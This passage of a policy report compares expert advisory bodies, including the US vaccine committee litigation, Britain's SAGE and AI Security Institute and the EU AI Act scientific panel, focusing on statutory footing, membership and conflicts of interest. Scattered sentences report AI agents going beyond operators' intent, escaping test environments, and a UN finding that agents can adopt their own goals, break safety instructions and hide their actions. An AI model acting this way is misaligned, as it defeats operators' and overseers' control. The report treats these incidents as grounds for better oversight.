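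On 9 June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, and two days later he began to appoint new ones. In the following months the new committee voted to weaken the recommendations on Covid-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccination at birth. Kennedy's department also changed recommendations without ACIP's involvement. In May 2025 he had ordered the CDC to stop recommending the Covid-19 vaccine for pregnant women and healthy children. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of vaccines the agency routinely recommends for children from 17 to 11.

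The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Boston, Brian Murphy, suspended the January changes, three of the new committee's votes and 13 of Kennedy's appointments. The orders were preliminary, so he found that the groups were likely to win but did not finally decide the case. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, reasoned that the laws that mention ACIP would make no sense if the CDC could change the vaccination schedule without it. The government had relied on the secretary's general power to "assist" and "advise" the states on public health. Its lawyer said this power was so broad that a court could not review even a policy of encouraging people to catch measles. Murphy answered that a specific law prevails over a general one, so the CDC must at least consider the committee's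 recommendations.

Although no single law required the CDC to consult ACIP, the judge inferred that duty from several and relied on it to suspend the January schedule within ten weeks. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that the government did not appeal against the suspension of the schedule or of the votes.

The ruling on membership is weaker. FACA requires an advisory committee to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026), the judge found that the medical groups could sue because Kennedy had removed them from ACIP's working groups, and that the new committee probably failed the balance requirement. At the appeal hearing on 6 October, the chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain what allowed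 a court to block the 13 appointments. He also asked whom a badly composed committee harms. Malone and Malone's *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger* reports that another judge asked the medical groups' lawyer whether they would still have been harmed if the disputed committee had adopted the recommendations they wanted. The lawyer said they would. Robert Malone, one of the two writers, was a Kennedy appointee to the committee, so he is an interested party, but the account agrees with the news report on Barron's doubts.

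Earlier legal challenges based on the rule requiring balanced membership have failed. *ACIP Goes Back to Court* (Malone and Malone, 2026) notes that a court rejected the claims of advisers who sued after the Biden administration removed the members of two scientific committees at the Environmental Protection Agency in 2021. The vaccine case differs because Congress has given ACIP a part in deciding who gets free vaccines, so its membership affects patients. If the appeal court sides with the government, a health secretary will be able to replace a whole committee at any time, provided he then consults the members he has chosen.

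Murphy's order did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members and left ACIP without enough members to vote. It has not met since. In August 2026 the US drug regulator approved Moderna's new flu vaccine for adults aged 50 and over. According to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*, insurers do not have to cover it because no lawful committee has recommended it. Older recommendations remain in force, and the insurers' trade association has promised that, until the end of 2027, insurers will keep paying for vaccines that ACIP has recommended.

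The government blames the court for the standstill, arguing that any new appointee would probably need a judge's approval. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the health department did not invite nominations until 30 October, more than seven months after the ruling. Demasi (2026), in *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*, notes that nominations close on 31 December and that the notice does not specify whether the department will replace the whole committee or only some members. ACIP will therefore probably remain without a working membership into 2027. A gap that long would be worse for an AI panel, because its earlier recommendations would not cover a new model.

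A duty to act on advice can weaken the legal protection of the advisers who give it. In 2025 the Supreme Court considered another group of health experts, whose recommendations bind insurers, and observed that the group had stopped being an advisory committee when Congress made those recommendations binding. Murphy (2026), in *Scheduling Order*, therefore asked both sides whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) still applied to ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the medical groups replied that it did, because ACIP's recommendations create duties for insurers only after the CDC's director adopts them. The Supreme Court had upheld the other group's powers partly because the health secretary can dismiss its members at will. In American law, at least, experts with binding powers may have to accept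 more political control than experts who only advise.

A statutory requirement that a body exist protects it less than any other provision. A 1986 Act of Congress requires the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, but the committee last met in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). CIDRAP's *After revising charter, HHS seeks nominees for its National Vaccine Advisory Committee* reports that the health department rewrote the charter in the summer of 2026 to urge members to consider "alternatives" to vaccination, such as a healthy lifestyle, and then sought new members. The department kept the committee that the law requires, but left it unused for well over a year and then changed its purpose.

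### Boards that a president can close

The US AI Safety and Security Board had much less protection than this. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Department of Homeland Security to create the board. The department named 22 members in April 2024, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with academics, public officials and civil rights leaders. In November the board produced a framework setting out responsibilities for the use of AI in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure.

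On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order. Within a day or so the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. The board had lasted about nine months. The department had created it on a president's instruction, under a law that lets the secretary exempt such groups from FACA, so a lawsuit over balanced membership would have had little chance.

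The department's decision also removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which is a closer model for AI incidents. That board reviewed major hacks and was in the middle of investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies. In 2023 the department had asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it the power to demand evidence, but Congress had not acted. Legislation could have made members removable only for misconduct, or required the department to complete any inquiry already begun. A law that only required a board to exist would still have let the department dismiss all its members.

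A body created by executive action can survive a change of administration. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, founded under Biden in 2023, continued under a new name and with a new purpose. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and puts its funding at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Trump's officials evidently found a testing body useful, at least on a small budget, but had less use for a board of outside advisers picked by a previous administration.

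### What informality gains

SAGE has no statute, no permanent members and no guaranteed budget, and it has served under eight prime ministers from two parties. The government called SAGE for an earthquake in Nepal in 2015. When engineers feared in August 2019 that a damaged dam at Toddbrook reservoir in Derbyshire would collapse, the government could call specialists in dams and flooding. It did not need a law covering either event, and the experts could meet without waiting for an appointments process.

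A body created by legislation would probably lose some of that speed. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the Commission adopted the rules for the panel in March 2025, and the members took office in June 2026, twenty-two months after the Act. Britain's AI Security Institute was at work within months of the government's 2023 decision to build expertise on advanced AI. The EU panel also already has the legal maximum of 60 members, so if an incident needed a specialist it lacked, the Commission would have to wait for a vacancy or hear the specialist as an outside witness.

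An informal body also gives opponents less to challenge in court. A company facing a costly restriction has an incentive to look for procedural mistakes, and a law with more rules about who may advise and how creates more opportunities for them. The litigation over ACIP began as a defence of independent expertise and has left the United States without a functioning vaccine committee. An AI company might use the same arguments against a panel whose members it considered hostile.

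The main weakness of an informal body is that it works only while ministers want advice. Prime ministers have kept SAGE because they found it useful and because dismissing famous scientists in an emergency would look bad. Neither motive is dependable for AI. A government that hopes to attract AI investment, or is anxious about relations with Washington, could decide it would rather not have a panel's opinion in writing. With no duty to ask, it would not call the experts, and probably nobody outside government would notice. Legal remedies matter most in this situation. In 2022, campaigners used the Climate Change Act to persuade the High Court that the government had not given Parliament enough detail about its plans to cut emissions. They could do so because the Act put a specific duty on ministers, and a judge could check whether they had met it.

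The strongest arguments for and against a statute concern different provisions. Duties on ministers make the arrangement permanent and give advisers the right to a hearing, while a free choice of experts allows a quick response from people suited to the event. A law could require ministers to seek advice within a fixed time after defined types of incident and to publish a reply, and leave the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to choose the participants. Disputes would then mostly be about whether a minister had asked for advice and replied, which a court can settle from a few documents. In the ACIP case, by contrast, Murphy had to review each appointee's qualifications in turn, and six months later the appeal judges were asking whether he should have done so. The law would not protect the experts, however, and a minister who had to ask for advice would still have some influence over whom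 the chief scientific adviser invited.

### The UK AI Security Institute

British ministers have talked about putting the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing since at least November 2024. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that month that legislation would make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body with more independence from his department. The bill did not appear. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and narrowed its work, dropping questions such as bias. Ministers did not need a vote in Parliament to do this, because no statute defined the institute's purpose.

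The AI Security Institute has no basis in statute today. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on the page where its directors published their November 2026 letter to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget added £120 million to its funding, but a later budget could take that money away.

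The summer's attacks revived the case for legislation. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September, the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) described a series of incidents in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, but he announced no bill on advanced AI. In October the government said it was "examining stronger legal protections" and preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no movement towards a government bill under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. A bill from the backbench MP Alex Sobel would prohibit superintelligent AI, but it has no government support and Mondaq expected it to stall.

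MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want legislation in the next parliamentary session, but their proposal differs from Kyle's. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, they want a new statutory regulator, separate from the institute, with powers to demand independent checks, pause risky training and tests, and stop a model from going on sale. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

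Leaving enforcement to a regulator, rather than to the advisory body, is a sound division of work. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path, keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developers while calls for regulation grow. Giving the institute enforcement powers could put some of that contact at risk. Companies may see little difference, though, if the institute passes whatever it finds straight to a regulator. A bill would need to settle what the institute may pass on and whether companies can refuse it access.

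Even under the committee's plan, the institute should not be the only source of advice after an incident. Narayan's list of recent incidents includes one the institute reported. Ministers would need someone else to examine an escape from the institute's own tests, and a panel of outside scientists is the obvious choice.

The institute depends on political interest, which is currently high. Its directors warned in a letter dated 29 November that existing safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Prime Minister Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee the next day and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. His office published the letter that afternoon.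 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that he requested its publication, has asked the companies to be open and has offered them the institute's help with independent testing. No statutory body in the table has had a quicker hearing from a head of government. But if Burnham had disliked the letter, he could have kept it private, and no law would have obliged him to reply.

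## Choosing members and keeping them independent of AI companies

Most people who understand advanced AI models well work for the companies that build them, used to work there, or test models with the companies' permission. Whoever appoints an advisory body must decide which of these ties to allow. The EU chose its panel by open competition and bars company employees. SAGE has no such bar, and its chair can invite experts from industry as well as from universities and government, depending on the emergency.

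### Sixty seats and thirty countries

The European Commission invited applications for the EU Scientific Panel in June 2025. Its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of influential research, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. Several of these areas relate directly to incidents, including autonomous cyberattacks, models that copy themselves out of a company's systems, and loss of control. Applications closed on 14 September, and the members took office almost a year after the call opened.

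The panel should include between one and three nationals of each of the 27 EU countries and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which share the EU's single market. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60. The European Commission may leave a country unrepresented if no applicant from there meets the criteria, or if the quota would leave the panel short of some expertise. Between equally qualified candidates, it must prefer the under-represented gender. Qualified applicants who are not appointed join a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave before their two-year term ends.

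On the European Commission's list of members, nationals of the 30 countries hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has at least one member, Liechtenstein has none, and seven countries have the maximum of three. The other 11 members include Bengio, who is Canadian, and experts from the United States, Britain, China, Egypt and Ukraine.

Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, objected to the quotas before the Commission had chosen the panel's members. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) wrote that national governments had forced the quotas on the Commission, which needed their approval for the regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert in such a young field, and urged the Commission to use its right to make exceptions. He wanted specialists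 who had tested advanced models themselves, and enough members in their twenties and thirties to do the work. He thought earlier EU expert groups had too many generalists.

The Commission's stated reason for the quotas is fair geographical representation, but there are practical reasons too. National authorities can ask the panel for help, and a member who knows a country's institutions and language will be more useful to them. Safeguards on AI models tend to work less well in smaller languages, so a failure may show up in Estonian before anyone notices it in English. Governments may find it easier to accept a finding against a large American company if the panel includes one of their own nationals.

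The quotas probably did less harm than Zenner feared, because they depend on nationality, not on where people work. Wijk holds a Swedish seat but works for METR, which is based in Berkeley, California. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the panel's Irish chair, belongs to the same research centre in England as an Italian member and a Spanish one, and two other members used to work there, according to the University of Cambridge. Only the Commission has seen all the applications, so outsiders cannot tell whether a national quota kept out a stronger candidate.

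A panel chosen by open call can still draw heavily on a few networks. ELLIS, an association of European machine-learning researchers, counts ten of its own people among the 60 members. Some concentration is normal in a small field, and ELLIS covers many universities, but members may know each other well and hesitate to criticise work by friends or former colleagues.

### SAGE's invitation list

SAGE can assemble its members within days. In January 2020 the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, drew up the first list of invitations with the secretariat. The list included people who had modelled earlier epidemics such as Ebola.

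Heather Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, thought SAGE had given good advice under great pressure. But Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that SAGE had no systematic process for bringing in a diverse range of experts. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint scientists who were already "known". The Scottish government's advisory group came together through existing networks and had no expert in ethics or health economics.

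The group that modelled the epidemic for SAGE relied heavily on Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. One participant, Leon Danon of the University of Bristol, believed a broader group would have given more robust advice. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the group on public behaviour, told the inquiry that there had been no time to search widely and that only people who could get away from their jobs and homes could contribute much.

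The list of experts for an AI emergency would probably be even narrower. The chief scientific adviser would need people who know how AI agents behave in long tests, and in Britain most of them work for UK AISI, a few universities, a few non-profits or the AI companies.

Whitty warned the inquiry against inviting every interest, since a very large group leaves little room for real debate. Hallett accepted this but recommended a register of experts willing to serve in different kinds of emergency, refreshed through open calls for applications. She also recommended standard terms of appointment that set out a participant's role and likely time commitment, give access to support and security advice, and provide payment for people who have to spend time away from their main jobs. More than 350 scientists contributed to SAGE's Covid-19 work over two years, and scientific advisers in the pandemic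 were usually unpaid.

The UK Government (2026) replied on 25 March that its science office already keeps a register for SAGE and would improve how it selects experts during the year. It described open calls as a longer-term ambition, because many applications would take staff and time to assess and a register has to stay small enough to use in a crisis. It added that no register can cover every emergency. The government promised less on pay than Hallett had asked for. By 2027 the office will review participants' terms and write guidance on when to compensate universities, other institutions and private companies whose staff spend long periods on SAGE.

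Pay affects independence as well as fairness. Unpaid work favours people whose employers can afford to lend them, and in AI the richest employers are the companies under scrutiny. The government's reply mentions private companies, so ministers should clarify before an AI incident whether the government could end up compensating OpenAI for the time of a scientist who was advising on OpenAI's own models. The register would also be a good place for declarations of interest, so that officials do not have to start checking for conflicts on the first day of an emergency.

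### The EU independence test, clause by clause

Under the AI Act, panel members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Article 68, as published on ai-act-law.eu, also bars them from seeking or taking instructions from anyone, including ministers and companies. The Commission's 2025 regulation specifies that, during their term, members may not be employees of a provider, or in a contractual relationship with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

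The rule covers every provider, not only the company under review. The Act defines "provider" broadly enough to include a university that releases a model under its own name, as the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL did in 2025 with Apertus, a general-purpose model. Read literally, the rule would bar every professor at either university from the panel.

The rule against employees of AI providers clearly excludes an engineer at Google DeepMind. It does not exclude an employee of a non-profit that Google pays to test its models, because only the member's own employer counts and such a non-profit is not normally a provider.

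Members may not have a contract with a provider that could affect their independence. This covers consultancy, paid testing and probably confidentiality agreements. The qualifier "that could affect their independence" is essential, since anyone who pays for ChatGPT has a contract with a provider. It is unclear whether the qualifier also applies to the ban on employment, but it should, because otherwise professors at universities like ETH would be excluded for no good reason. The Commission left the qualifier out of its call for applications, which barred any contractual relationship. The regulation is the binding text, so a member who signed a small contract in 2027 could argue that it could not affect their independence.

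Members must be independent of AI companies throughout their term of office, and the call for applications extended this condition back to the date they applied. A researcher who left an AI company on 13 September 2025 could still have applied the next day. The rules also do not stop a member from joining a provider the day after the term ends, although the duty of confidentiality continues.

Other interests, including shares, research grants and a spouse's job, do not automatically disqualify anyone. Members must declare them, and the Commission decides whether they amount to a conflict. The declaration covers jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, expert testimony and research support for the member or their research institution over the past five years. Members must also list current shareholdings worth more than €10,000 or carrying at least 5 per cent of the votes, any relevant patents, and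 interests of partners, parents and children that could undermine the member's independence. Anyone who submits an incomplete form is rejected.

The Commission publishes the declarations of all 60 members in one file with their biographies. Readers can look up who has employed or funded a member since about 2020, but the standard form has no column for amounts, so a €2,000 lecture fee can look much the same as a €200,000 contract. The Commission commits to publishing each form while the member serves, and asks search engines not to list it. A lawyer or journalist checking in 2029 who was behind a 2026 alert may need to have saved a copy.

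Miles Brundage, an American member, was a policy adviser at OpenAI until October 2024, and Jacob Hilton, a British member, was a researcher there until 2023. Both had to declare this, and both were eligible. Neither case suggests that a past job makes someone loyal to the company. Hilton wrote publicly in 2024 that when he left OpenAI, he signed a promise not to criticise it only because he would otherwise have lost shares he had already earned. Shares that a former employee still holds can matter more than the past job, because their value depends on how well the company does.

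### Organisations that test models for companies

The hardest cases are evaluation organisations, which test other people's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. According to The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'*, the Commission has also hired METR, the testing firm EquiStamp and the research group Epoch AI to help its officials recognise signs that people are losing control of a model. Wijk sits on the panel that advises the same officials. The panel also includes Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models for deceptive behaviour, and Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI, which looks for weaknesses in companies' safeguards.

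All three men can pass the EU test, because their organisations are not providers and any contract with a company would normally be with the organisation. The test would apply to Wijk personally only if he had signed an agreement with OpenAI in his own name, such as a confidentiality agreement, when he took part in the August investigation there.

But evaluators can have other conflicts of interest. METR does not charge companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Its work depends on that access, which a company can withdraw. An evaluator who missed a problem when testing a model before release would also be judging their own work if the panel later examined that model. The contracts with the Commission create a more ordinary conflict, because a panel member who recommends more research on loss of control may be recommending work for their own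 employer.

If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, the regulation requires it to check whether this could affect a task the member is already doing for the panel and, if so, to give that task to someone else. This rule does not apply when the Commission or a company hires the member's employer. In those cases the Commission must rely on its general power to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks.

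Zenner argued that the panel could not work without independent evaluators. He accepted members with research grants or testing contracts from industry, as long as enough others had no such ties and the panel as a whole was impartial. A year earlier, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, had taken the opposite view in a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators, so nobody could "manage" conflicts of interest on the panel. It wanted the Commission to avoid such conflicts altogether and, if necessary, put conflicted experts on the Advisory Forum, a separate body for industry, campaigners and other interested parties.

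ICCL's best argument is legal. In March 2024 the EU's highest court annulled a refusal to authorise a medicine because one of the experts who advised on it had ties to a rival product. A provider could use that judgment to challenge a decision to restrict its model. Zenner's idea that the panel can balance out its members' interests would be a poor defence, because the court's concern was one person's participation.

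ICCL was probably too optimistic in expecting the Commission to find enough excellent academics without conflicts. Most members do work at universities, but a professor who has never had access to an unreleased model will find it hard to judge a company's account of how one escaped. The panel can include both independent academics and evaluators with company ties if it limits the evaluators' tasks. Evaluators should help with methods, general research and incidents at companies they have no ties with. When the panel considers an incident they have already investigated or a model they have tested, they should explain their findings and leave the drafting and voting to others. An ordinary task needs only a rapporteur and two contributors, so the panel can usually do without them.

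### Whether conflicts change advice

The best evidence on how advisers' financial interests relate to their votes comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It records the votes by name and discloses many members' financial interests, so researchers can compare the two.

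Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health-policy researcher, published the largest such study in 2014. It covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with no financial ties to the drug industry, members with ties only to the company seeking approval, and members with ties to both that company and its competitors.

Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in its favour (odds ratio 1.49). If members without ties split 50–50, about 60 in 100 members with such ties would vote for the company. Members who also had ties to competitors did not vote clearly differently from members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, well within chance). The effect was much larger for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone (odds ratio 4.97), equivalent to about 83 votes in 100 on the same assumption.

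The study cannot prove that money caused these votes, because a drug's maker may offer paid work to specialists who are already enthusiastic about that type of drug. The FDA also keeps some people with serious conflicts off its committees, so the study may miss the strongest effects. A vote in a company's favor is also not necessarily a mistake.

An earlier study suggests that conflicts of interest can have little effect on final outcomes. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one participant disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of members stepped aside. Removing the votes of everyone with a conflict would have made most results less favourable to the drug under review, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

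In 2020, Camilla Nejstgaard and colleagues combined the available studies of guidelines, committee reports and other medical advice. They found that documents by authors with financial conflicts of interest were about 26 per cent more likely to make favourable recommendations. For advisory committee reports alone, the figure was 20 per cent, but the confidence interval just included no effect.

Nobody appears to have done a comparable study on AI, and the medical results are hard to transfer because an FDA vote usually concerns one company's product, so ties to a competitor may offset ties to the applicant. After an AI incident, the remedy might be an industry-wide halt to certain cybersecurity tests, and every company would then have the same interest. METR's links with three companies would offer less protection against bias there than Pham-Kanter's results suggest.

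The other difference is that the medical studies mostly count votes. On each case, the EU panel's most influential member will probably be the rapporteur, who decides which evidence goes into the first draft and how strongly to word it. One biased vote among 60 rarely matters, but a biased first draft can affect how the other 59 members see the case. Conflict-of-interest rules should therefore be strictest for rapporteurs.

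### Exclusion, disclosure and the alternatives

Excluding people with ties to AI companies is the simplest remedy and the easiest to defend in court, but it loses the most expertise, particularly if it extends to people whose employers have worked with a company. Suspending an outside role is a milder remedy. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, is suspending his board roles at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai until his term ends in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026). Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI envoy appointment*, reports that four campaign groups still want him removed, partly because he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens. Suspension is weak protection because someone who expects to return to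 a company still has a reason not to offend it.

Disclosure lets an advisory body keep an expert who has a conflict of interest while warning the people it advises. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. Those advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about the incentive than when they did not, and the volunteers did not correct for it enough. But later experiments by Loewenstein and Sunita Sah found that advisers who must disclose conflicts try to avoid having any. The EU's public declarations may therefore help mainly by encouraging experts to avoid conflicts before they apply.

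How well disclosure works also depends on who reviews the forms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. In March 2026, its conflict-of-interest committee reported no conflicts among the authors chosen for the next assessment. National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests* summarises a Guardian investigation, which found that two lead authors work for the oil company Saudi Aramco. The IPCC had listed one of them under Imperial College London, where he holds an honorary post. The EU's AI Office helps to run the secretariat that identifies conflicts, but it also needs the experts' help, so an ethics officer from outside the office would be a better judge of difficult cases.

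The UN's AI panel accepts company employees. Secretary-General António Guterres chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 applications. His nominees included researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN pre umelú inteligenciu*. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report named its donors but not the amounts they gave, and contained no declarations of members' interests.

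This became more important on 21 September, when the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its finding that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. To a Google researcher, that finding reflects badly on a competitor but also on Google, which trains agents too. The criticism was severe, so company ties do not seem to have softened it much. Governments could still judge it better if they knew which members worked on the text and what interests they had.

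For a panel of 60, recusal (stepping aside from a single task) works better than exclusion. The Commission can keep members out of particular meetings, drafting work, discussions or votes. But stepping aside from the vote on an alert has the same effect as voting against it, and the panel cannot change that in its own rules. The Commission should amend the regulation so that only members who are free to vote are counted.

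A waiting period would stop people from leaving a company one day and applying the next. The European Food Safety Authority, which also relies on outside panels, requires a two-year wait after many kinds of paid work for industry. A similar rule would have kept Brundage off the AI panel until October 2026. Knowledge of a company's methods goes out of date quickly in AI, so a wait that long would lose useful expertise, and six months or a year would be more sensible. The food authority also limits industry funding to a quarter of the research budget that an expert manages. An AI panel needs a limit like that more than a long wait, provided that the limit counts computing credits as funding.

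The last option is to hear company scientists as witnesses, as the EU panel can do at hearings. Only OpenAI's staff could explain how the company had built the test environment its agents escaped from. Witnesses can answer questions and then leave, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. SAGE has no equivalent role. Its participants join the discussion, and its observers, mostly officials, listen and report back to their departments. A company scientist should not have either role, because participants and observers both hear the experts' doubts before the government does. SAGE's chair could instead invite a company scientist for a single agenda item.

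### A member with a past contract

Suppose the panel includes a security researcher at a Dutch university. Between January and May 2025, OpenAI paid her €40,000 to test whether its models could break into computer systems, and she signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. She applied to the panel in September 2025 and joined in June 2026. In October, the AI Office asks for help with its questions to OpenAI about the summer's attacks.

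Her paid work ended before she applied, so it does not disqualify her. But her confidentiality agreement is still a contract with a provider, and it could affect her independence if it stops her from telling colleagues something relevant. The Commission should ask to see the agreement before it appoints her. If OpenAI will not release her from the relevant parts, she should at least stay out of all work on the company.

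She must declare the consultancy, its dates and OpenAI's name. She should also declare how much she was paid, although the form does not require it. Assume that OpenAI has released her and that it was her only industry client, the situation in which the FDA study found a bias. The Commission could then divide the work as follows.

| Task | Should she take part? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting questions for OpenAI | Yes, after reminding the others of her contract | She knows how such tests work, and the AI Office decides what to ask |
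| Leading or drafting advice on OpenAI | No | The drafter has the most influence, and other members can do it |
| Reading OpenAI's confidential documents | No | Only the rapporteur and contributors have access |
| Voting on an alert about OpenAI | No | A provider could use her vote to challenge what follows |
| Describing her 2025 tests at a hearing | Yes, as a witness | Nobody else on the panel may know what they covered |
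| Advising on an incident at Anthropic | Yes, after declaring her tie to a competitor | Criticism of Anthropic could help her former client, so she should not lead the work |

The case for keeping a panel member out of the vote is weaker if she has tested models for several companies rather than one, but she still should not draft advice about any of them. If OpenAI offered her new testing work during her term, she would have to turn it down or leave the panel.

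## Ministerial ties and access to decision-makers

An expert with no ties to any AI company still depends on the government that asked for advice. Officials write the questions, keep the minutes and influence who hears the result. Britain and the EU manage this dependence differently. In Britain, a senior civil servant chairs SAGE and presents the scientists' advice in person at the crisis meeting. An academic chairs the EU panel, which sends its advice to the AI Office, and the office decides what to do with it.

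### From a SAGE meeting to the cabinet

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser is one of the most senior civil servants. Patrick Vallance held the post from 2018 to 2023. In *Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance*, written for the Covid-19 inquiry, Vallance (2023) explained that he answered to the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, and through him to the prime minister.

Officials set most of SAGE's questions, and a poor question can delay the answer. Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, found that some requests during the pandemic were for more detail than the evidence could support, while others were so vague that the scientists had to find out what the government wanted to know. Departments also sent requests straight to SAGE's sub-groups, some with almost impossible deadlines. Whitty thought senior scientists and officials should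 have sorted the requests together from the start.

The chief adviser has the final say on who attends. After each meeting, the secretariat, normally from the Government Office for Science, drafts the minutes and the chairs approve them. The wording is easiest to change at this stage. The Covid-19 minutes recorded a consensus, left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist in the modelling group, told the inquiry that a single view gives ministers too few options and steers them towards one policy. Officials who had heard the debate could have challenged the minutes, but Hallett was unsure whether they felt able to.

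Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, made a good case for consensus advice. He argued that a prime minister who heard several opinions would simply ask which scientist to believe, and then base the decision on that one person's view. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, estimated that reaching consensus took two days at most. That delay is acceptable in most epidemics, but the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted three days.

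The chief adviser then usually presents the advice to ministers. The UK government expects SAGE's representative in COBR to explain the full range of its views, including those from outside their own speciality. The scientists could not easily check whether this happened, because all their contact with decision-makers ran through Vallance and Whitty, who did not report ministers' discussions back to them. This arrangement protected the scientists from political influence, but one sub-group's chair told the inquiry that their advice often seemed to disappear into a "black hole".

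Whoever takes scientific advice to ministers needs to know where they are making decisions. In mid-March 2020 the government moved much of its Covid-19 work from COBR to new ministerial groups. Vallance still briefed Downing Street, but until May it was less clear to him how scientific advice reached those groups. The same could happen with AI. The government's crisis manual now recommends two cabinet committees in a major emergency, one for strategy and one for operations, and Burnham has announced a separate cabinet committee on AI. Under its guidance, SAGE sends its advice to COBR. The Cabinet Office should decide in advance who takes that advice to the two emergency committees and the AI committee.

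Britain also has a problem specific to AI, because the Government Office for Science belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the likely lead department in an AI incident. The office's staff could therefore have to draft minutes that criticise their own department. The chief adviser reports to the cabinet secretary, which offers some protection.

### From the EU panel to the Commission

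The EU panel recommends a chair and vice-chair by simple majority, and the European Commission appoints them. The Commission's rules do not specify what happens if it disagrees. According to the Commission's page on the panel, members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Neither is a Commission official. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore takes no orders from a superior in Brussels, but he also lacks an office there where he could learn what is being planned.

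The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly supply the panel's secretariat. The secretariat checks that members follow the rules of procedure and publishes the panel's opinions. An official who wanted to delay an ordinary opinion might need only to raise a procedural query, since the two-week limit for alerts does not cover such opinions.

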